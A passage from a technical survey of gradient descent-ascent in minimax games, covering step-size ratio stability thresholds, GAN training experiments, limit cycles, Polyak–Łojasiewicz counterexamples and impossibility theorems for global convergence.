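The method finds the ratio at which an eigenvalue reaches the imaginary axis. Since J_τ is real, a purely imaginary eigenvalue iω comes with a partner −iω, and the two add up to zero. The method builds a larger matrix from J_τ, with eigenvalues equal to the sums λᵢ + λⱼ of pairs of eigenvalues of J_τ. The determinant of this matrix is a polynomial in τ that vanishes whenever some pair adds up to zero. Control theorists call such a function a guard map. The polynomial's largest positive root is τ\*, and if it has no positive root, the point is stable at every ratio.

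With one variable per player, the determinant is 4 tr(J_τ) det(J_τ). Only the trace can change sign, so the threshold is again a/c. In general, Fiez and Ratliff reduce the calculation to finding the largest positive real eigenvalue of a matrix whose number of rows is the product of the two players' numbers of variables. The resulting τ\* is exact, but their value for τ₀ is only an upper bound on where instability begins.

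In one of their simulations, they built a polynomial that behaves like the four-variable example near the origin but also has local Nash points elsewhere. From the same starting point, GDA converged to the origin with τ = 0.75, circled near it with τ = 2, and reached a local Nash point with τ = 5 and τ = 12. (The paper gives the stable range of the origin as 0 to 2, but its own eigenvalues put the lower end at 1/2.)

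The ratio also affects which of several stable points GDA finds. In another of their games, GDA with τ = 1 went from (−10, −2) to a local Nash point at about (10.6, −9.0). With the larger ratios they tried, it converged to a much closer local minimax point at about (−11.0, −11.0).

Earlier convergence proofs for noisy gradients used step sizes whose ratio grows without limit as both go to zero. Fiez and Ratliff note that the faster player then settles too quickly in practice, which can stall progress. With a fixed ratio above τ\*, the point is exponentially stable for the flow, so the standard theory for decreasing step sizes applies near it.

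### The cost of a large ratio

The thresholds are hard to use in advance because computing τ\* requires the second derivatives of f at the solution, which the algorithm has yet to find. The calculation also involves a matrix that would have 10¹² rows if each player had a million variables.

Choosing a very large τ to be safe slows the first player down. The fast eigenvalues grow in proportion to τ, so η has to shrink in proportion to 1/τ. The second player's step then stays about the same, while the first player's becomes tiny.

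For f = −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2, the threshold is 1 and the Schur complement is 3. With the best η for each ratio, the long-run number of steps for a tenfold reduction in distance is:

| τ | Eigenvalues of J_τ | Best η | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.05 ± 1.82i | 0.015 | about 6,100 |
| 2 | 0.5 ± 2.40i | 0.083 | 108 |
| 4 | 1.5 ± 3.12i | 0.125 | 22 |
| 8 | 3.5 ± 3.43i | 0.146 | 6.4 |
| 16 | 10.4 and 4.6 | 0.133 | 2.4 |
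| 100 | 95.9 and 3.1 | 0.020 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 996 and 3.0 | 0.002 | 381 |

Just above the threshold, rotation dominates, so the steps must be short. The eigenvalues become real at τ ≈ 13.9, and raising τ further only widens the gap between the fast and slow directions.

Fiez and Ratliff found the same pattern in the Dirac-GAN, a toy model in which all the real data sit at zero, the generator outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator multiplies its input by a number ω. Near the solution θ = ω = 0, the objective is θω/2 plus a constant. The eigenvalues of J_τ are ±i√τ/2, and no ratio τ makes the flow converge.

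A penalty on the discriminator's gradient subtracts (μ/2)ω² from f, for some μ > 0. This makes the solution a strict local minimax point that is stable at every τ. In simulations with μ = 0.3, τ = 8 converged faster than τ = 16, even though its path still rotated. The smallest real part of the eigenvalues is 1.2 at τ = 8 and 1.07 at τ = 16. A larger penalty can also slow convergence, because at large τ the slow eigenvalue approaches 1/(4μ), which decreases as μ grows.

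### Trained networks

The same penalty has a similar effect in general GANs, according to a theorem by Fiez and Ratliff that builds on work by Mescheder and co-workers. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the generator reproduces the data exactly at the solution and that the discriminator is zero around the data. The block f_xx is then zero, so the solution is never a strict local Nash point. Apart from directions in which the solutions form a continuous family, it is a strict local minimax point and stable at every τ.

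When f_xx is zero, the rank of the Schur complement cannot exceed the number of discriminator parameters. The theorem therefore also implies that the discriminator needs at least as many parameters as the generator, not counting those flat directions. The paper states only the weaker requirement of at least half as many.

In 2020, Fiez and Ratliff tested ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with images of 32 × 32 pixels. They kept the generator's initial learning rate at 0.0001 and multiplied the discriminator's by τ. The Fréchet Inception Distances (lower is better) after 300,000 updates with μ = 1, averaged over three runs, were:

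| τ | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 5.72 |
| 2 | 18.5 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 17.7 | 4.95 |
| 8 | 18.5 | 5.21 |

These scores use a moving average of the generator's parameters, which improved the results at every ratio on CIFAR-10. With μ = 10, a ratio of 4 again gave the best scores on both datasets after 150,000 updates, and a ratio of 1 gave the worst.

The rise and fall resembles the toy examples, where a moderate ratio is best. Stability thresholds probably don't explain it, since with this penalty the solution should be stable at every τ. A difference in speed is a more likely explanation. The experiments do not isolate the effect of the ratio, because the generator's learning rate stayed fixed and a higher τ therefore always meant a higher learning rate for the discriminator. Training also differed from plain GDA by using RMSProp and the alternative generator loss that Goodfellow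 and colleagues recommended.

Many practitioners update the discriminator several times for each generator update for the same purpose. Near a solution, this has a similar effect to increasing τ, but it needs more gradient evaluations per generator update.

It remains unclear which kind of point trained GANs reach. The end points that Berard and colleagues measured appeared mostly stable, but the generator's own curvature ruled them out as local Nash points. A strict local minimax point can look like this, as in the example from Daskalakis and Panageas, but so can the four-variable point that solves neither problem. Telling the two apart requires the discriminator's curvature in every direction and the Schur complement, neither of which can be determined from the largest eigenvalues of J. When the generator and discriminator have different losses, there is also no single f to apply the minimax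 test to.

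## Cycles and convergence far from a critical point

The eigenvalues of J at a critical point describe the flow only near that point, and that region can be small. In an earlier example, the origin was exponentially stable, yet every path that started more than 0.142 away from it escaped. Guaranteeing convergence from all starting points requires a condition on J everywhere.

### When all paths approach each other

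Suppose that at every point, every eigenvalue of S, the symmetric part of J, is at least some fixed μ > 0. Let z(t) and w(t) be two solutions of the flow, and let u = z − w. Then

½ d|u|²/dt = −uᵀ(F(z) − F(w)).

The difference F(z) − F(w) is the average of Ju over the straight segment from w to z. At each point of that segment uᵀJu = uᵀSu, which is at least μ|u|². The right side is therefore at most −μ|u|², and

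|u(t)| ≤ e^(−μt)|u(0)|.

Any two paths approach each other at rate μ or faster, so following the flow for one unit of time shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor. Such a map has exactly one fixed point. That point is the only critical point, and every path converges to it.

GDA inherits this if F also has a Lipschitz constant L. One step changes the squared distance between two points to

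|u|² − 2ηuᵀ(F(z) − F(w)) + η²|F(z) − F(w)|² ≤ (1 − 2ημ + η²L²)|u|².

The factor is below 1 for η < 2μ/L². The best step size under this estimate is μ/L², which gives a factor of 1 − μ²/L². The same bound gave only local convergence earlier, because μ and L were measured at a single point.

The condition on S means that f is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, however strongly x and y are coupled. F is then called strongly monotone. *On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm* (Cai, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) cites the exponential convergence of both the flow and GDA in this case as a textbook result. If μ is zero, F is only monotone, so distances between paths of the flow never grow but need not shrink, as the circular paths for f = xy show.

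### A limit cycle

Where S has negative eigenvalues, paths can settle into a limit cycle. This is a closed path that is isolated: nearby paths spiral towards it or away from it. The circles of xy do not qualify, because their neighbours are also closed. Hsieh and colleagues obtain a limit cycle by adding a small term,

f = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), with ε > 0.

The flow is dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x + ε(y − y³), and its only critical point is the origin. There J has trace −ε and determinant 1, so the origin is unstable. The squared distance R = x² + y² changes at the rate

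dR/dt = 2ε(y² − y⁴).

For small ε the path is nearly circular. Over one turn, y² averages R/2 and y⁴ averages 3R²/8, where R is the squared radius, so the average of dR/dt is εR(1 − 3R/4). R grows when it is below 4/3 and shrinks when it is above, so the cycle lies close to the circle of radius √(4/3), about 1.155.

Eliminating x turns the flow into d²y/dt² = ε(1 − 3y²) dy/dt − y. After rescaling y, this is the van der Pol equation, which models an electrical circuit that keeps oscillating by itself. It has exactly one cycle for every positive ε, and the cycle attracts every path except the one resting at the origin.

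This minimax problem has global solutions at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The slope of f in x is 1 or −1 at these points, so neither is a critical point and GDA cannot stop at either.

The cycle is an attractor, meaning a compact set that the flow maps onto itself and that uniformly draws in all paths from some neighbourhood. By the earlier theorem of Hsieh and colleagues on attractors, noisy iterates therefore converge to the cycle with probability as close to 1 as desired, provided they start close enough to it and take small enough steps. The steps must also shrink over time, no faster than 1/k and slightly faster than 1/√k. The theorem covers GDA, optimistic GDA, the extragradient and proximal point methods, and a method that estimates gradients from values of f. It also covers schedules in which a gradient-based method takes several steps of y per step of x.

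A run of bad gradient estimates could push the iterates out of the neighbourhood, so the theorem holds only with high probability and requires small steps. Noise also pushes the iterates off the unstable origin, and they then approach the cycle.

Hsieh and colleagues conclude that success on xy is a poor test of an algorithm, because an arbitrarily small change to f can create a cycle that also traps the extragradient method. With a constant step size η, whether the method is trapped depends on how η compares with ε. The corrected equation for the extragradient method adds an inward drift of −ηR to dR/dt, so the average of dR/dt becomes (ε − η)R − ¾εR². If η is below ε, the iterates circle at about R = (4/3)(1 − η/ε). If η is somewhat larger than ε, they reach the origin, where y is at a local minimum of f instead of a maximum. For GDA the drift points outwards, and the circle grows to about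 R = (4/3)(1 + η/ε). If the step size shrinks towards zero, it eventually falls below any ε, which is why all these methods have the same cycle in the theorem.

A second example is meant to show a good solution that algorithms cannot reach:

f = x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y), where φ(s) = s²/4 − s⁴/2 + s⁶/6.

In simulations by Hsieh and colleagues, an unstable cycle surrounds a stable critical point near (0.08, 0.4), and paths that start outside this cycle go to a larger, stable one. So an unstable cycle can be the boundary of the region from which the flow converges. But the enclosed point is a poor example of a solution, because f_yy is about 0.37 there, which puts the second player at a local minimum. The point is a local maximin point. The printed proof that the cycles exist also has a gap, so the simulations are better evidence for them. The proof uses a ring that the flow supposedly cannot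 leave, but the flow points outwards at (1, 1), on the ring's outer edge.

### Reading the stability of a cycle

Linearisation still works on a cycle, but it has to follow the path all the way round. Let p(t) be a closed path with period T. A small displacement u from it obeys, to first order,

du/dt = −J(p(t))u.

Solving this over one period gives u(T) = Mu(0) for some matrix M. One eigenvalue of M is always 1, because a point displaced along the cycle stays on it, slightly ahead or behind. If all the other eigenvalues have absolute value below 1, the cycle attracts nearby paths exponentially.

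With one variable per player there is only one other eigenvalue, and it equals the determinant of M:

exp(−∫ trace J dt), with the integral taken over one period.

The trace is f_xx − f_yy, which equals −ε(1 − 3y²) in the first example of Hsieh and colleagues. At the origin it is −ε. On the cycle, y² averages about 2/3, so the trace averages +ε and the eigenvalue is about e^(−2πε). For ε = 0.01, each turn reduces the distance to the cycle by about 6%.

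In higher dimensions M usually has to be computed numerically, but an exception is a flow with rotational symmetry whose cycle turns at constant speed. The cycle becomes a fixed point in coordinates that rotate with it, and the flow becomes dw/dt = −F(w) − Kw, where the constant matrix K generates the rotation. The ordinary eigenvalue test then applies to J + K. The direction along the cycle gives a zero eigenvalue, and the cycle is exponentially stable if all the other eigenvalues have positive real part.

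### Polyak–Łojasiewicz conditions

In ordinary minimisation, convexity is not necessary for global convergence. A function g satisfies a Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition if, for some constant C and all x,

g(x) − min g ≤ C|∇g(x)|².

Every critical point is then a global minimum. Under gradient flow, g falls at the rate |∇g|², which is at least (g − min g)/C, so the gap to the minimum shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t/C). The two-sided PL condition, the natural version for games, requires the same inequality for f as a function of x for every fixed y, and for −f as a function of y for every fixed x, with the same C.

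*PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (Mourrat, 2026) constructs a smooth function of two variables that satisfies the two-sided condition and has the origin as its only critical point, but whose flow circles forever from an open set of starting points. Near the origin, the function is the coupled quadratic with b = 1 and a = c ≈ 0.253, so the flow spirals in. Further out, the flow conserves X⁴ + Y⁴, where X and Y are the coordinates after a rotation by 22.5 degrees, so its paths are closed curves shaped like rounded squares.

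The construction works because, for one variable on a closed interval, the PL condition restricts curvature only where the slope is zero. It requires f_xx to be positive where f_x = 0, and f_yy to be negative where f_y = 0. Both conditions apply at a critical point, so it is a strict local Nash point and exponentially stable. Elsewhere, S may have negative eigenvalues. Mourrat therefore draws the level lines first, with one point of zero slope in x on each horizontal line and one point of zero slope in y on each vertical line, and then assigns values of f to them. The flow also has closed paths in a variant that is strongly convex in x and satisfies the PL condition in y.

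Mourrat's theorem concerns the flow with equal speeds for both players. The closed paths form a continuous family, as they do for the function xy, and no other paths converge to them. Mourrat expects the result to extend to GDA but leaves the proof to later work.

Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, proves a result for the algorithm itself, and for a range of step-size ratios τ. The PL condition applies only to y here:

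½|∇y f|² ≥ m(Φ(x) − f(x, y)), where Φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y).

The aim is to make the gradient of Φ small, and κ = L/m measures the difficulty. Let Δ be a bound on how far Φ starts above its minimum. Ha proves that if τ lies between 1 and a certain constant times κ², then for any nonincreasing step sizes fixed in advance, there is a function on which |∇Φ|² stays above a fixed multiple of LΔ at every iterate. This holds for both simultaneous and alternating updates with exact gradients, even though Φ in these examples is a convex quadratic.

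The construction starts from √2 u·a, where the first player controls u, the second controls a, and both are two-dimensional vectors. The flow moves in circles, but for u ≠ 0 the maximum over a is infinite, which violates the PL condition. Subtracting |a|² makes the maximum ½|u|², but it also damps the motion into a spiral towards zero. Ha therefore gives the second player two more variables, b, and subtracts ½|R(a, b)|², where R is a specially designed function. For every a there is some b with R = 0, so the maximum is still ½|u|². But b lags behind such a value as a moves, and the extra term then pushes a in the way needed to cancel the damping. In the resulting cycle, u moves around the unit circle.

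In rotating coordinates, the cycle has one zero eigenvalue and five with negative real parts, so it is exponentially stable. For small enough steps, GDA therefore stays in a tube around the cycle where |u| is at least 1/2. To cover larger steps, Ha adds a seventh variable and reshapes the function so that the large initial steps land exactly on the cycle.

Changing the units of y, as in the previous section, turns this example for equal steps into one for ratio τ. Relative to the curvature in y, the coupling becomes √τ times larger and any curvature in x becomes τ times larger. Because Ha's function is linear in x, κ only needs to be of order √τ, which gives the κ² in the theorem. Mourrat's function curves in x, so the same change of units would cover ratios only up to order κ.

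Cycles can also persist when the players randomise their choices. For mean-field Langevin games, which reward spread-out distributions, Cai and colleagues prove exponential convergence when the payoff is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y. *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow* (2026) gives a counterexample to convergence when the payoff is shaped like a double well in each variable. If the coupling is strong and the reward for spreading is small, the distributions stay close to the limit cycle of the noiseless flow for all time.

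### Games with nowhere good to converge

Perhaps a better algorithm could avoid all these cycles. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, proves that no algorithm can do so in every game without giving up something basic. Letcher calls an algorithm reasonable if it meets two requirements:

- It comes to rest only at critical points.
- With suitable settings, such as a small enough step size, it converges to a strict maximum only from a set of starting points of measure zero. A strict maximum is a critical point where S is negative definite, so each player's own curvature is wrong in every direction.

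Letcher then constructs a game whose only critical point is a strict maximum, even though each player's loss goes to infinity far from the origin. A single loss that grows this way always has a global minimum, but a game need not have any point where an algorithm should settle. A reasonable algorithm must either diverge to infinite losses for both players or stay bounded without converging, which Letcher calls cycling.

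The two losses differ from f and −f only by terms that the respective player cannot influence, so GDA moves exactly as it would with one shared f. Letcher also gives a simpler example with a single f:

f = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4.

Its flow satisfies dR/dt = 2R − 2(x⁴ + y⁴). Since x⁴ + y⁴ lies between R²/2 and R², R grows when it is between 0 and 1 and falls when it is above 2. Every path except the one resting at the origin therefore approaches the ring between radii 1 and √2. The ring contains no critical point, so by the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem for flows in the plane, each of these paths approaches a closed orbit. Letcher proves that, on this function, GDA, its alternating version, the extragradient method, optimistic updates, consensus optimisation, symplectic gradient adjustment and several other methods almost surely stay bounded but do not converge when their step sizes and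 weights are small.

It follows that when a reasonable algorithm has bounded iterates on this example, no continuous measure of its progress can decrease at every step until it stops. Letcher also alters the first game inside a small disc so that its only critical point becomes a strict local Nash point. Even then, for any given reasonable algorithm, shrinking the disc can bring the probability of missing that point as close to 1 as desired.

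### A topological barrier

Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, find a different obstacle in constrained games, where each player must stay in a set such as a box. Their target is the set A of first-order Nash equilibria, the points where neither player can improve to first order by moving in an allowed direction.

Their main theorem is about sets and maps in general. Let K be a compact space that can be shrunk continuously to a point within itself, as any box can, and let A be a compact subset with a hole, such as a loop. (The exact condition is that A has non-zero Čech cohomology in some positive degree.) Then no sequence of continuous maps from K to itself can have both of these properties:

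- Every map leaves every point of A where it is.
- For any neighbourhood of A, however thin, some finite number of the maps in succession carries the whole of K into it.

The reason is easy to see for a loop, which can be shrunk to a point inside K. If applying N of the maps carried K into a thin neighbourhood of A, then applying them to each stage of the shrinking would shrink the same loop to a point within that neighbourhood. The hole makes this impossible.

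The theorem covers the flow, changing step sizes, and projected GDA, which moves each iterate back to the nearest allowed point. It also covers extragradient, optimistic and momentum methods if their memory stays in a compact set without holes and has one fixed value at every equilibrium. If the update does not change over time, the second property holds whenever A is stable and attracts every starting point. The theorem therefore rules out a stable global attractor, and so also rules out any continuous Lyapunov function that is zero exactly on A and decreases everywhere else.

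A quadratic f is enough to produce the hole. With x and y in the cube [0, 1]³, and with the signs changed so that x minimises, the example is

f = −φ(x) − ½|x − y|², where φ(x) = x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₂.

The second player's best response is to copy x, so y = x at every equilibrium, and x is either at the centre of the cube or on a loop of six of its edges. Soleymani and colleagues also prove that the barrier holds under small changes to f and for approximate equilibria within a small enough tolerance.

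The example also shows how much the theorem leaves open. The worst case for x is max_y f = −φ(x), which is 0 on the loop and positive elsewhere (1/4 at the centre), so every point of the loop is a global solution of the minimax problem. Projected gradient descent on −φ with small steps reaches the loop from every starting point except those on one diagonal of the cube, from which it converges to the centre. Every starting point therefore leads to an equilibrium. However, the convergence is not uniform over starting points, because points close to the centre first move away from it, and the closer they start to the diagonal, the longer they can take.

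Soleymani and colleagues list further ways round the barrier: randomised or discontinuous methods, methods that aim for one selected equilibrium, and methods that keep moving along the set of equilibria. Letcher's theorem does not assume continuity, and it also applies to randomised methods. The theorem is the more serious obstacle for training because it concerns games with no acceptable limit, whereas the quadratic game has a loop of solutions.

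### Guarantees and their price

These results still allow global convergence for restricted classes of f. If F is monotone and a solution exists, the extragradient method converges to a solution with a small enough constant step, but it requires two gradient evaluations per step. Chavdarova, Hsieh and Jordan (2022) note in *Continuous-time Analysis for Variational Inequalities* that this guarantee for extragradient and optimistic methods does not extend to general problems.

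Under the two-sided PL condition, Mourrat points to earlier proofs that modified versions of the flow converge if one player moves sufficiently faster than the other. With the condition on y alone, GDA with τ of order κ² makes the gradient of Φ small. The price is speed, because x must move slowly. To bring the typical size of the gradient below δ, the number of steps needed in the worst case is of order

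κ²LΔ/δ² + κ⁴LΔσ²/δ⁴,

where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise. Ha proves that no fixed ratio with non-increasing steps can improve on this order.

Smoothed-AGDA, a modified method that Yang and co-workers introduced in 2022, alternates the updates and also pulls x towards a centre that slowly follows it. For small enough δ, and with a slightly stronger condition on the starting point, it reduces κ² to κ in the first term and κ⁴ to κ² in the second. Without noise, this makes the bound a hundred times smaller at κ = 100 if the hidden constants are similar. They may not be, because in the version Ha analyses, the centre covers at most 1/(230,400κ) of its distance to x per step.

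Letcher cites a proof that descent on ½|F|² converges globally when the coupling is strong enough, but the limit may not be useful, as in the earlier examples. Letcher also lists convergence proofs for linear-quadratic games and for f whose values and first three derivatives are bounded, and notes that none of the classes with known proofs included GANs. Letcher left open whether limit cycles occur in GAN training at realistic scale, as did Hsieh and colleagues.
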